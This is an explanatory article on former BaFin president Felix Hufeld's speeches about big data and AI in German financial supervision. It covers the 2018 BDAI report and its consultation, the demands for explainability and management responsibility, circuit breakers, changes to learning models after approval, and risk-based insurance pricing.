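# Felix Hufeld's speeches on big data and AI as president of BaFin, 2015–2021

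## Hufeld, BaFin and the 2018 report

Felix Hufeld was president of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin), which supervises banks, insurers and securities markets in Germany, from March 2015 to spring 2021. In those years, the firms BaFin supervised began using machine learning, software that learns patterns from existing data and applies them to new cases, for tasks such as assessing borrowers, pricing policies and settling claims. Large technology companies, which already knew a great deal about their users, were also moving into payments and other financial business. Hufeld spoke about both developments in Germany and abroad. In June 2018 BaFin published a study of about 200 pages that he had commissioned, *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* ("Big data meets artificial intelligence"), and most of what he later said about algorithms draws on it. BaFin shortens "big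 data and artificial intelligence" to BDAI.

### What BaFin may do

The German legislature created BaFin in 2002 by merging three federal offices, one each for banks, insurers and securities trading. Hufeld (2017), in *Opportunities and challenges in supervision and regulation*, told a business audience in Leipzig that they were merged because banks and insurers had begun to compete for the same customers with similar products, and separate offices no longer suited such a market. BaFin checks whether firms are solvent and how they treat investors and customers. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, monitors banks, and BaFin decides what to do about the findings. The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banking groups since November 2014.

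In Leipzig, Hufeld distinguished supervision, which applies existing law, from regulation, which makes new law and is the legislature's job. BaFin supervises, but it also advises on new rules in Berlin, in Brussels and in global committees, so its president has some influence on laws but cannot enact them. The Federal Ministry of Finance oversees BaFin, which also puts it under parliament's scrutiny. Hufeld (2016) had already said in *Speeches at the 2016 BaFin annual press conference*, "An authority does not make the law, it applies existing law". He added that a supervisor could not settle open legal questions ahead of the legislature and the higher courts.

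A bank or insurer needs the supervisor's approval to use an internal model, its own risk model, to calculate how much capital it must hold. Hufeld could therefore say in his speeches what BaFin would refuse in such models. When he wanted a say over companies that offer no financial services, he could only make the case to lawmakers.

Since 2015 BaFin has also been responsible for collective consumer protection. It may intervene when a firm unlawfully harms the interests of many consumers, but someone with a claim against a bank must go to a court, a consumer centre or an ombudsperson. Competition policy is also outside BaFin's remit. Hufeld (2019) reminded financiers in *Key Regulatory Questions on Big Data Analytics and Machine Learning* that BaFin was not the Federal Cartel Office and had no mandate to choose a market structure.

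### Hufeld before 2015

Hufeld came to supervision late, after a career in business. According to BaFin's *Felix Hufeld new Chief Executive Director for Insurance Supervision* (2012), he started as a lawyer, became a consultant at The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which later worked on the 2018 report, and then headed group development at Dresdner Bank. He ran the insurance broker Marsh in Germany, Austria and northern Europe from 2001 to 2010, according to Abbey's author note to *The Economics, Regulation, and Systemic Risk of Insurance Markets*. Rantum Capital, the investment firm he joined after BaFin, says in its biography *Felix Hufeld* that he entered public service in 2013, when he took charge of insurance supervision.

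Two years later he succeeded Elke König, who was leaving for Brussels to head the EU's board for winding up failing banks (Hamblin, *A new head for the BaFin*, 2015). Hufeld also remained acting head of insurance supervision until October 2015 (BaFin, *Frank Grund to become Chief Executive Director of Insurance and Pension Funds*, 2015). His insurance background influenced his speeches, where his usual example of a process that runs without people was an insurer assessing a risk or handling a claim. He left office after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard.

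### The speeches, 2015 to 2021

The statements below are the New Year addresses together with his main speeches on technology and on BaFin's work.

- 8 July 2015, Bundesbank symposium on banking supervision, Frankfurt: attacks on banks' computer systems. The trade journal Kreditwesen (2015) printed the speech as an article in September.
- January 2016, New Year reception, Frankfurt: life insurers' reserves, bank capital and fintechs (young companies that offer financial services built on new technology), according to a trade-press report, *Bafin-Chef Hufeld verteidigt Zinszusatzreserve* (2016).
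- 10 May 2016, annual press conference, Frankfurt: Hufeld took low interest rates, digitalisation and regulation in turn.
- 28 June 2016, BaFin-Tech, Frankfurt: equal treatment of fintechs and established firms. About 200 people came to this first BaFin conference on fintechs, BaFin (2016) reported.
- 10 January 2017, New Year reception, Frankfurt: Hufeld (2017), in *BaFin’s New Year press reception 2017*, covered interest rates, regulation, digitisation and Brexit.
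- 25 January 2017, G20 conference, Wiesbaden: when and how to regulate digital finance, in Hufeld's *What are the potential opportunities and risks of the digitisation of finance* (2017).
- 9 October 2017, forum of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, Berlin: a welcome address on innovative business models, Hufeld's *FATF FinTech and RegTech Forum 2017* (2017).
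- 19 October 2017, Leipzig Economics Society: Hufeld explained BaFin's history, its mandate and European banking supervision.
- 30 November 2017, Consumer Protection Forum, Frankfurt: whether digital finance is a blessing or a curse for consumers, in Hufeld's *The digitalised financial world* (2017). Big data was on the agenda in BaFin's *Programm Verbraucherschutzforum 2017* (2017).
- 17 January 2018, New Year reception, Frankfurt: Hufeld (2018), in *New Year press reception of BaFin 2018*, spoke mainly about Basel III, the global capital rules for banks, and MiFID II, the EU's rules on investor protection.
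- 10 April 2018, BaFin-Tech, Berlin: the opening speech, Hufeld's *Eröffnungsrede zur BaFin-Tech 2018* (2018), at the conference where BaFin presented six theses on BDAI.
- 4 October 2018, conference of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, Washington: four observations on BDAI, in Hufeld's *CFTC’s FinTech Forward 2018 Conference* (2018).
- 15 January 2019, New Year press conference, Frankfurt: Hufeld (2019), in *BaFin’s New Year Press Conference*, began with Brexit and went on to banking rules, technology companies and money laundering.
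- 19 June 2019, roundtable of the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of financial firms, Frankfurt: Hufeld discussed machine learning.
- September 2019, BaFin-Tech, Bonn: artificial intelligence and cryptoassets, before 400 guests, as BaFin (2019) reported.
- 18 October 2019, ESE Conference, Munich: platforms, BDAI and BaFin's own use of it, in Hufeld's *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2019).
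- 6 November 2019, "Future of Finance" conference, Frankfurt: Hufeld (2019), in *Regulatory answers to technological challenges*, spoke about outsourcing, algorithms and Libra, Facebook's planned currency.
- 22 November 2019, conference of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), Paris: much the same questions for a capital-markets audience, in a text BaFin put online in January, Hufeld's *Regulatory answers to technological challenges* (2020).
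- 16 January 2020, New Year press conference, Frankfurt: European supervision, money laundering and weak bank profits, before about 40 journalists, according to BaFin's *Götterfunken and New Year’s resolutions* (2020).
- 21 January 2021, a written address in place of the reception: the pandemic, Wirecard and Brexit, in Hufeld's *New Year’s Address 2021* (2021).

Hufeld said almost nothing about AI in his New Year addresses to journalists. The texts for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 do not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm". He spoke instead about the issues that took up most of BaFin's year, such as life insurers struggling to earn the returns they had guaranteed, the final negotiations over Basel III, and banks moving from London to Germany. In January 2019 he spoke half an hour before the House of Commons was due to vote on the Brexit deal.

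In his New Year addresses, Hufeld discussed technology mainly as a source of competition. In 2017 he asked what would stop companies with huge stores of customer data from running financial services on the side. A year later he wondered what would become of banks if newcomers sold financial products mainly to collect data and did not need the income. In 2021 his only remark on the subject was that digital competitors were growing fiercer. The addresses alone would give the impression that AI was a minor matter, and in BaFin's daily work it probably was.

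Hufeld's interest in technology companies is older than his interest in algorithms. In the 2015 article in Kreditwesen he pointed out that Google held a licence for electronic money in London and Facebook one in Ireland, that PayPal had a full banking licence in Luxembourg, and that Alibaba had gone from running an online marketplace to handling payments, taking deposits and lending to traders. His detailed statements on AI begin with the study and fall almost entirely between April 2018 and November 2019.

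### Making the report

Hufeld gave his reasons in an interview published in German in BaFin Journal (2018) and in English as BaFin's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He said that supervised companies now had entirely different means of storing and analysing data, and that this would change how they provided financial services. In his view, BaFin had to understand the change before it could discuss what should follow for supervision and regulation.

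Three outside partners worked on the study for several months with BaFin's own specialists in banking, insurance, securities, consumer protection, risk models and IT. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) handled the technical side. BCG contributed its knowledge of the markets. Partnerschaft Deutschland, a consultancy that is owned by public bodies and works only for them, helped set up and manage the project. According to Gerold Grasshoff, a senior partner at BCG, the team started from Fraunhofer's analysis of the technology, inferred opportunities and risks for banks, insurers and capital markets, and only then asked what supervisors should do.

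Grasshoff and Stefan Wrobel, the director of the Fraunhofer institute, both spoke of "tremendous potential". Their optimism warrants some caution, since Grasshoff advised banks on digitalisation and Wrobel's field was machine learning. In the same interview, Hufeld talked mostly about management's responsibility, tracing how an automated process reaches its decision, and customers who do not know what their data are worth.

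BaFin defined artificial intelligence in the first footnote of the 2018 report as, in simple terms, the interplay of mass data, sufficient computing resources and machine learning. Hufeld told the IIF in June 2019 that "big data plus computing resources plus machine learning" equals artificial intelligence. In machine learning, a computer improves at a task from examples, without a programmer spelling out each step. Big data supplies enough examples to make the method worthwhile, and better hardware lets firms process them. The definition excludes programs that only follow hand-written rules, however elaborate. It also excludes machines with general human intelligence, which Hufeld called "visions for the future". This definition is practical for a supervisor because it covers the systems whose behaviour nobody wrote down beforehand.

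### The six theses

BaFin presented its conclusions two months before the report itself. At BaFin-Tech in Berlin on 10 April 2018 it put forward a two-page paper with the same title as the report, BaFin's *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). Each of its six theses joins an observation to a consequence:

1. The race for financial data has begun, and the financial system could come to depend on data companies outside the regulatory framework.
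2. Predictions are becoming harder to trace, and supervisors will not accept a model that a firm presents as an unexplainable black box.
3. BDAI speeds up automation, but responsibility stays with the firm's management.
4. Firms can now gain intimate knowledge of individual customers, and they must use BDAI for those customers and not against them.
5. BDAI innovations need consumers' trust, so customers must have real control over their data.
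6. Innovation strains the capacity of the rules to adapt. Regulators should therefore rely on principles, stay neutral between technologies and apply the same rules to the same business with the same risk.

These were findings more than opening questions. BaFin repeated the passage on dependence on data companies almost word for word in the report's summary.

### Publication and consultation

The German report appeared on 15 June 2018, according to BaFin's *Big Data und Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Hufeld dated the English edition to August 2018 in a footnote to his Washington speech, which would be about two months later.

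Roughly 100 pages of the report are market studies of banks, insurers and capital markets, and 22 cover the implications for supervision. BaFin found that banks and insurers were only starting to use BDAI, while capital-market firms were further along because they had long worked with large data sets and algorithms. In a note at the front, BaFin called the report a "speculative study" that developed scenarios, and said the legal assessments did not describe its administrative practice. The report was therefore not guidance, and banks could disregard it without breaking any rule. Hufeld similarly wrote in the foreword that nobody could offer final answers on a subject that moved so fast.

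BaFin held a public consultation from 16 July to 30 September 2018 and sent out a questionnaire. It received 31 replies from industry associations, individual institutions, German and foreign authorities, and academics. The consumer federation vzbv replied on 24 September and the fund industry's association, BVI, on 28 September, both under the title *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* (2018).

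Two BaFin employees, Jörn Bartels and Thomas Deckers, summarised the replies in the agency's *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (March 2019). All the respondents welcomed the discussion. Most thought the existing rules adequate in principle, though some wanted guidelines on how to apply them to big data and AI. They disagreed about whether to widen the notion of systemic importance, the status of firms whose failure could endanger the financial system. Bartels and Deckers kept the replies anonymous and weighted them equally, so a single institution counted for as much as an association speaking for many. They admitted that the resulting majorities were not representative, so the view of most respondents is a poor measure of opinion in the industry.

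Hufeld gave his initial view of the replies in an interview printed with the summary. He took up the respondents' point that suppliers of cloud services, data or algorithms could become essential to finance without offering a financial service themselves, and concluded that supervisors would have to look at chains of companies as well as single firms. He also asked which data a bank or insurer really needs to assess a risk. Some respondents had called a duty to make algorithms explainable unreasonable, while others wanted BaFin to set specific requirements. Hufeld did not commit to either position. He said that supervisors would not "shoot from the hip" and that industry and academia should first develop good practice, after which BaFin would consider whether to derive standards from it. BaFin had not yet evaluated the replies, and he set no date for doing so.

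### One report, many speeches

In Washington in October 2018, Hufeld told his American audience that some of his material came from the report and from an article in BaFin's new journal, *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). His four observations were close to the April theses: people must answer for algorithms, automated decisions need safeguards, new systemic risks are growing, and innovation depends on consumers' trust. The safeguard he had in mind was the circuit breaker, which halts trading on an exchange when something goes wrong. In the American trade press, FIA's *BaFin's Hufeld calls for expanded oversight to address risks of big data* (2018) led instead with his wish to supervise "components" of companies like Amazon and Google.

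Hufeld gave each of his 2019 speeches a new opening (the band Kraftwerk for the IIF, lederhosen in Munich, Star Trek in Frankfurt, the Lumière brothers in Paris) and then returned to the same few problems. He rejected versions of the excuse "it wasn't me, it was the algorithm" in Bonn, Munich, Frankfurt and Paris. From June onwards he also asked, at the IIF and in Munich, Frankfurt and Paris, how long an approval can last if the approved model goes on learning. He therefore made fewer separate arguments than the number of speeches suggests, but the repetition shows which points he thought important enough to take to every audience.

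The report won Hufeld support in Berlin. According to BaFin, Jörg Kukies, state secretary at the Finance Ministry, said at the Bonn conference that he had read all 200 or so pages, and credited the report with reinforcing BaFin's place at the front of the global debate. Because the ministry oversees BaFin, his praise is better evidence of the report's standing in government than of its quality.

In Munich Hufeld added a description of BaFin's own use of the technology. Its ALMA project was to search the transaction reports that investment firms must file, normally by the end of the next working day, for signs of insider trading and market manipulation. BaFin's analysts, IT experts and data scientists were testing methods that group similar traders together and flag those who behave unlike their peers, with thresholds that drew on the analysts' experience. Hufeld made the same demand of the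 project as he did of banks. It was to contain no black boxes, and a human expert would decide which cases were suspicious.

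## Who answers for an algorithm

Hufeld refused to accept black boxes, models whose results nobody can trace to reasons, whether from banks or from his own staff. He based this on an existing legal duty. Section 25a of the German Banking Act makes a bank's management board responsible for a proper business organisation, and insurers have a similar duty. In his 2018 article for BaFin's journal, Hufeld argued that an algorithm belongs to the firm's organisation just as an employee does. The board may give either of them a task, such as settling a claim, but it remains responsible for the result. People in the firm must therefore be able to understand and check the decisions that matter, and so must the supervisor. A black box makes this impossible, so BaFin would not accept one. Hufeld advised boards not to accept one either, since it could be a sign of "a dysfunctional business organisation".

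Hufeld also had practical reasons. In Paris he described platforms that analyse and manage whole investment portfolios. If nobody can see how such a platform works, people discover its errors late, and a closely integrated system can turn them into severe losses. In the 2018 article he called it a myth that decisions are objectively better just because an algorithm made them. An algorithm's errors can be harder to notice than a clerk's, and they usually affect far more people.

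The comparison with employees exposes a gap in the argument. Boards already answer for thousands of people whose thinking they cannot inspect, and they control them with training, limits and spot checks. By that standard, a firm might control an opaque model just by testing its results. Hufeld's argument must therefore also assume that controlling an algorithm requires some understanding of how it produces its results. The best support for this assumption is scale, because one bad model can repeat the same mistake in every file. The assumption is strong for a model that decides on thousands of loans but weak for one that sorts incoming mail. Hufeld allowed for this, writing that supervisors should intervene according to the risk of the application.

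On 15 June 2021, after Hufeld had left, BaFin put the point about management into writing in its principles for the use of algorithms in decisions. It described the principles as preliminary ideas for minimum requirements that firms could already use as guidance. BaFin wrote that senior managers are responsible for all significant business decisions, "even if they are based on algorithms". They therefore need enough technical expertise themselves, and reports they can understand. In 2017, BaFin had made it easier for IT specialists to join the management of supervised firms.

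### How much explanation is enough

Hufeld distinguished transparency, which is full understanding of how a system behaves, from explainability, which is knowing the main factors behind a decision. He did not ask firms for transparency in this sense. Explaining a refused loan would require knowing that, say, two missed payments counted most against the applicant, but not how the model treats every possible applicant. In the interview that BaFin printed with the consultation replies, he cited the Fraunhofer institute's view that transparency is often impossible and explainability far easier to achieve.

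Hufeld became less sure about explainability over time. In 2018 he wrote that it was "now possible to ensure the explainability of complex analytical processes". In June 2019 he asked the Institute of International Finance "what level of explainability is ultimately enough?" and had no answer. That November he told an audience in Paris that explainability gets harder as the AI gets more complex. He kept the ban on black boxes while admitting that he could not say what counted as one. A bank planning to use a neural network could not have learned from his speeches whether BaFin would approve it.

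BVI, the fund industry's association, opposed him on principle. In its consultation reply, it wrote that systems using big data and AI base their decisions on millions of data points that keep changing, so an explanation can cover only the algorithm's design and the quality of its results. It argued that if a firm could describe each decision with simple rules, it could use a simple rule-based system instead. This is a good argument against demanding transparency but a weaker one against demanding explainability, because a few factors may account for most of one decision even when no short set of rules describes the whole model.

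Other critics in BaFin's summary wanted supervisors to check how accurate and stable a model's forecasts are, and feared that stricter demands would put banks at a disadvantage to unregulated technology companies. Respondents on the other side said that customers often ask why a firm turned them down and can correct wrong data only if they know the reasons. They also proposed that a firm build a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to a particular decision, and use the simple model to identify the reasons.

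Such explanations can mislead. In *Machine learning in risk models*, a consultation paper published in July 2021, BaFin and the Bundesbank called explanation methods highly promising but warned that they are themselves models "with assumptions and weaknesses", many of them still in testing. A model built to imitate a complex one may reach the same answer for a different reason, and a board that trusts it will be too confident. Doing without explanations is also risky, because a model can learn accidental patterns that exist only in its training data, and good results may hide the fault. Explanation methods can help find such patterns, and the authorities suggested using them together with tests on data the model has not seen and comparisons with traditional methods.

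The paper was softer than Hufeld had been on whether accuracy can justify a black box. According to the paper, a black box can be "entirely justified", for example by better predictions, provided that the modellers show why the gain is worth the loss of understanding. Supervisors' tolerance depends on what the bank uses the model for. The June principles similarly require firms to give reasons for choosing a complex model and to weigh its better predictions against its complexity.

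Banks doubted that machine learning was a special case. The German banking associations' joint committee, GBIC, told the European Banking Authority that machine-learning algorithms are not in themselves more complex than traditional methods, and that complexity depends on how they are used. *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI* (Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock, 2022) also treats the two together in its discussion of model risk, which covers everything from simple rules to sophisticated machine learning. BaFin and the Bundesbank partly agreed. They noted that some insurers' existing internal models take about as much computing power to set up as a neural network, and that those who validate them may already have to rely on whether the results are plausible. An explainability rule therefore does not reduce accuracy by a fixed amount, and the firm has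 to compare the actual models.

*Machine learning in risk models* (2022), by BaFin and the Bundesbank, reports that most respondents to the 2021 paper thought only the final output needs an explanation, not every intermediate step. Some believed that explanation methods solve the black-box problem, while others believed they do not. A later speech at a joint festival of the two authorities recommended a "grey box" between explanation and performance. Supervisors should ask whether the model behaves as expected in cases that people can verify.

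BaFin's most concrete answer is an example in the June principles. A bank rates companies with an established method and adds a machine-learning model that looks for telling keywords in their annual reports. When the two ratings differ widely, a credit analyst decides. The analyst has to know which keywords the model used and how they affected the rating, but not how the whole model works. The explanation has to be enough for a particular person to do a particular job. This is a better test than a general level of explainability, though a firm has to work out what is enough for each use.

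### Circuit breakers for algorithms

Hufeld wanted safeguards that work before anyone understands the fault, because a system can go wrong within seconds. In the 2018 article he suggested that firms test a self-learning algorithm in a closed environment, then run it alongside the existing system, and keep monitoring it once it is in use. For live operation he proposed circuit breakers like those used on exchanges. He told the Washington conference that algorithms often use data produced by other algorithms, so one wrong decision can set off a cascade of others. An automatic interruption could stop the cascade, but he added that a badly calibrated one could make things worse.

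Respondents to the consultation accepted the idea of a circuit breaker, with limits. They saw more danger of cascades in banking and capital markets than in insurance, where customers start the main processes. They wanted data streams interrupted only in situations of extreme risk. They also said a self-learning algorithm should never trigger the breaker, because market participants could then no longer predict a halt. BVI thought cascades were possible outside exchanges but wanted firms to define what these might look like before anyone built protection against them.

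The June 2021 principles contain a version of the breaker for use inside a single firm. BaFin suggested three thresholds:

- Past the first, a person must approve a result that would otherwise go through automatically.
- Past the second, someone must also check the input data for oddities.
- Past the third, a "stopping rule" interrupts the process until the firm has examined the model.

BaFin also advised firms to prepare ways to continue business in the meantime. The thresholds are easier to introduce than a market-wide circuit breaker because firms don't have to coordinate with each other. For the same reason, they offer little protection against a cascade through several firms that are each still within their own limits.

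### When a model changes after approval

BaFin approves a bank's internal model at one point in time, but the bank uses it for years. If the model keeps learning, the version in use may soon differ from the one BaFin examined. The bank must report model changes and in some cases wait for approval, but nobody had defined how much learning counts as a change. Hufeld also asked how much a model should be allowed to adjust itself at all.

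In Frankfurt in November 2019, Hufeld suggested deciding in advance how far a model may change before the firm has to go back to the supervisor. Supervisors had so far reviewed mainly a model's design and inputs. They might instead have to look at its output, or at an "output corridor", a range within which the results must stay. He presented the idea as a possibility, as he had in Munich three weeks earlier.

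An invented example shows how a corridor might work. BaFin approves a bank's model that calculates €100 million of required capital and sets a corridor of €95 million to €105 million. The bank then retrains the model on new data. If the new version calculates €97 million for the same loans, the bank may use it immediately. If it calculates €108 million, the bank must go back to BaFin.

The rule is attractive because both sides know it beforehand and can check it easily. The bank can keep its model up to date, and BaFin spends no time on technical changes that hardly affect the bank's capital. But the €97 million total may hide large changes in how the model ranks borrowers. Suppose the bank has lent equal amounts to property developers and manufacturers, and the approved model required €60 million for the developers and €40 million for the manufacturers. The retrained model requires €30 million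 and €67 million. It still passes, even though it now ranks manufacturers as riskier than developers. If the new ranking is wrong, the bank will lend too cheaply to developers, and nobody will be able to tell from the total.

The version that calculates €108 million may be the better one, since it may reflect a real danger, yet it is the one that is delayed. If the corridor moves with each new version, a bank could also drift from €100 million to €97 million, €93 million and €89 million without a single review. BaFin could prevent that by tying the corridor to the original figure, and it could set separate corridors for different groups of borrowers. But with each addition it would be looking more closely at the inside of the model, which the corridor was meant to make less necessary.

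Some respondents to the 2018 report took a position close to Hufeld's. They argued that the duty to report a change already depends mainly on its effect on risk-weighted assets, the measure of a bank's lending used to set its required capital, and they saw no need for a new definition. Others wanted to exempt adjustments that a model makes through its own built-in process, and some warned that BDAI might lower capital requirements too far.

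BaFin and the Bundesbank decided in 2021 that output alone is not enough to judge whether a model has changed. Retraining can alter a model's structure, for instance the number of layers in a neural network. They wrote that this may count as a model change even if the relation between inputs and results has barely changed, because the earlier explanation and validation may no longer apply. On that view, the €97 million version might have to go back to BaFin after all. BaFin and the Bundesbank kept the other half of Hufeld's suggestion, that the two sides should settle things in advance. When supervisors approve a model, they must also assess how the bank plans to maintain it, and the bank's policy on model changes must take account of machine learning. A bank that wants to retrain very often has to justify it.

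Industry respondents told BaFin and the Bundesbank that neither training nor adjusting the settings that govern it should count as a model change, although certain events could trigger a review. That exemption is too broad, since a machine-learning model gets much of its structure from training. A purely structural test would be too strict, because every retraining alters something inside the model. A better test is whether the evidence behind the approval still holds for the new version. The authorities' reasoning points toward this test, but they gave only examples and no definition. BaFin's web page *BDAI* repeats that there is no clear line between maintenance and change and that supervisors need one.

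For some years the dispute was mostly about models that did not yet exist. Respondents in 2018 said that nobody was using BDAI in approved internal models, and by early 2022 there were only a few cases. Insurers did not expect to retrain risk models that used BDAI more often than traditional ones. Hufeld had described a model that changes "by the day, hour or even minute", but firms were not planning to use one like that for their capital calculations.

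This also helps explain why so many respondents thought the existing rules were sufficient. BaFin and the Bundesbank largely agreed. The rules for internal models apply whatever the technology, and BaFin's principles rule out a general approval procedure for algorithms, though internal models are among the exceptions. Hufeld himself had said that more regulation was not the main objective. But the existing rules are sufficient only if firms know what counts as a model change, and in 2022 respondents were still asking supervisors to refine the term.

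### BaFin's guidance of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, BaFin published *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, non-binding guidance on applying the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT risks in finance, to AI systems. DORA now gives Hufeld's rule about management a firm basis in this field, because it makes the management body ultimately responsible for IT risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date. BaFin advised firms to record every version of a model, have changes reviewed independently, and define warning signs of misbehaviour for systems that support critical functions.

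The guidance does not answer Hufeld's two open questions. BaFin expressly left out a model's mathematical method, its validation and its ability to adapt. But BaFin reported that firms now use AI in risk models to calculate capital requirements more precisely, so the questions have become more practical than they were in 2019. It also described a new form of the problem, in which a supplier may change an AI model without telling the firm that uses it, making the model harder to test.

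Hufeld's successor, Mark Branson, has spoken less about black boxes than about enabling digital progress while keeping the financial system stable, as he did in July 2025 in BaFin's *We want to enable digital progress* (2025). Reuters' *Germany's financial watchdog to monitor AI use at banks and insurers* reports that since 29 July 2026 BaFin has overseen certain uses of AI at banks and insurers, including systems that assess creditworthiness, and can impose fines. This oversight is meant to protect people's fundamental rights, so its purpose differs from that of approving a bank's capital model.

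### The same rule for BaFin

In the interview printed with the consultation replies, Hufeld said that supervisors would also need big data and AI for data-heavy work such as searching for market abuse, and perhaps later for preventing money laundering. People would remain responsible for that work too.

Hufeld had more plans than results in using big data and AI against money laundering. In Munich he said the technology was promising for checking customers' identities and monitoring transactions, and he wanted companies and authorities to analyse transaction data together. In autumn 2019 BaFin founded the Anti Financial Crime Alliance with 14 banks, the Federal Criminal Police Office and Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit, which receives reports of suspicious transactions. Hufeld warned that the technology was no "silver bullet". He thought the extent of its use to examine customers' behaviour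 was a question for political debate.

Hufeld wrote in 2018 that supervisors must be able to judge whether a detection algorithm finds suspicious payments and screens out harmless ones, and that they can demand corrections only if they have first set clear standards. Judging these algorithms by their results is especially hard because nobody knows how much money laundering goes unnoticed. Respondents therefore asked for feedback from investigators, because without it a model cannot learn which of its alarms were right. BaFin's 2021 principles include a cautious use of algorithms for a related task, checking payments against sanctions lists. An algorithm replaces one of two employees who make the same check. The other still checks independently, and a third person steps in when the two results differ.

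BaFin has gone further with ALMA, its market-surveillance project. It began using AI in the system in 2024, and Branson said the following June that the results had become more accurate, as Reuters' *German financial watchdog* (2025) reported. This is encouraging, though Branson heads the authority that built the system. Greater accuracy also does not show whether BaFin has kept black boxes out of the system, as Hufeld had required.

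## What firms may do with customers' data

A bank or insurer can explain exactly how it reached a price and still treat the customer unfairly. Hufeld wanted prices to match risk and people to keep their access to loans and insurance. These aims are hard to combine because the more a firm knows about its customers, the more of them it may price out.

In November 2017, Hufeld told BaFin's Consumer Protection Forum that insurers could price risks ever more precisely, which for a regulator was "thoroughly desirable". But he said that, taken to its logical conclusion, this could test the idea of the community of the insured, the policyholders whose premiums pay for one another's claims. *BaFin President Felix Hufeld on low interest rates, digitalisation and regulation* had already made the same two points in BaFin's annual report for 2016. In June 2019, Hufeld reminded the Institute of International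 Finance that supervisors sometimes demand different prices for different people. For example, the law requires a car insurer to charge a premium that fits the risk.

Hufeld described three cases in his 2017 speech. In the first, a computer finds that 95% of men with a customer's age, height and glasses prescription share certain characteristics and get no credit, but the customer believes he belongs to the other 5%. In the second, the firm's data about a customer are out of date. In the third, a health insurer sets a customer's premium based on his activity, heart rate and calorie consumption, as measured by a gadget.

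These cases need different remedies. The man refused credit was judged by a crude model, and more data might help him, since his income and past repayments are better evidence of his creditworthiness than his glasses. The customer with the outdated record needs a way to correct it. Only the health tracker raises a problem that can get worse as the data improve.

### Who pays for high risks

In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 people for a year against a loss of €20,000. For 900 of them the chance of the loss is 1%, so the expected cost is €200 each. For the other 100 it is 11%, so the expected cost is €2,200 each. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the insurer needs €400,000 and can charge everyone €400. If it can use its data to tell the groups apart, it can instead charge €200 and €2,200 and still collect €400,000.

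Fred Wagner and Kristina Zentner, insurance researchers at the University of Leipzig, defended the second way of pricing in BaFin's *The community of policyholders in an era of Big Data* (2019). They argued that individual premiums do not harm risk pooling, because the premiums together still cover the expected claims. The example supports them, since nobody knows which of the 900 will suffer the loss, and those who do receive €20,000 for a premium of €200. Full differentiation only removes the subsidy created by a common premium of €400, under which each of the 900 pays €200 more than their expected costs and each of the 100 pays €1,800 less.

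Wagner and Zentner added that a common premium is hard to maintain under competition. Suppose a rival offers the 900 a policy for €200. If all of them leave, the first insurer collects €40,000 from the remaining 100 people and expects claims of €220,000. If only half leave, it must raise the common premium to about €564, which gives the other half more reason to leave. An insurer that ignores the data out of solidarity could therefore fail, and then could not help the 100 either. BaFin describes its task as protecting both individual policyholders and the pool, and here protecting the pool requires a price that some individuals may be unable to pay.

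Hufeld called for two forms of solidarity. Policyholders should be able to share risks at appropriate prices through the law of large numbers, which makes average claims more predictable as the group grows. They should also share risks across generations, especially in long-term insurance. He said that in practice this limits how far premiums may vary, even where theory would justify larger differences.

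The law of large numbers still holds when prices are differentiated, so the dispute is about whether €2,200 is an appropriate price. Hufeld's argument about sharing across generations is better. He reminded the forum that a healthy young customer will grow old and become more prone to severe illness. Suppose everyone in the example spends 45 years in the cheap group and five in the expensive one. Over 50 years each person pays €20,000 under either system, but with the common premium nobody faces a bill of €2,200 in old age. This works only if customers cannot leave while they are young. The argument also does not cover someone born with an expensive condition, whom others would subsidise for life through the common premium.

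Wagner and Zentner assigned that subsidy to social insurance, where the healthy pay for the sick and the rich for the poor. They thought private insurance only balances risks. They conceded that individual premiums are hard on people who cannot change their risk, such as those with genetic risk factors, and that midwives' liability premiums were "actuarially correct but unaffordably high". They left open whether the public would find such prices fair. A high price may even help where people can change their behaviour; for example, a driver who sees a surcharge on the dashboard may slow down. But they wanted more research into which foods and sports affect health in the long run, and Hufeld also doubted that trackers would produce the hoped-for savings. Wagner sat on BaFin's administrative council, so this was not simply a dispute between the supervisor and outsiders.

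In his 2018 article for BaFin's journal, Hufeld asked who would bear the risks of people who could no longer afford cover, and whether it would be the taxpayer. Wagner and Zentner's proposed division of labour makes this question more pressing, because if private insurers stop providing the subsidy (€180,000 a year in the example), the state has to provide it or some people go without insurance.

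Most respondents to BaFin's consultation agreed with Wagner and Zentner that individual risk should decide whether and on what terms someone gets private insurance. Others feared that dividing customers into finer segments would endanger the basic principle of insurance. They suggested that legislators guarantee basic cover for needs such as health care, occupational disability and motor liability, as they had guaranteed everyone a basic payment account. If every insurer had to offer this cover, competitors could not undercut those that take on high risks, although low-risk customers would still have to pay for high-risk ones.

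More detailed data can also let insurers cover people they would otherwise refuse. In *Better insured with artificial intelligence*, the German insurers' association GDV gives the example of people with serious pre-existing conditions who want term life insurance. An insurer that cannot tell a well-controlled illness from a dangerous one may refuse people with either. The association has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound, and more data might help Hufeld's refused borrower for the same reason.

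### Risk and willingness to pay

Hufeld accepted prices that differ because risks differ, but he objected to "discrimination aimed only at maximising profits". Suppose one of the 900 earns a good salary and never compares offers. An insurer that learns this from account data could charge that customer €320. The extra €120 is unrelated to risk and reduces the customer's consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price.

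In the 2018 article Hufeld imagined an online shop where everything suits the customer and each price is close to the most that customer would pay. Because the products are tailored, the customer can hardly compare them with others. Hufeld granted that charging customers different prices is neither forbidden nor wrong in principle. He found it questionable when the seller knows almost everything about a buyer who cannot see what the seller knows.

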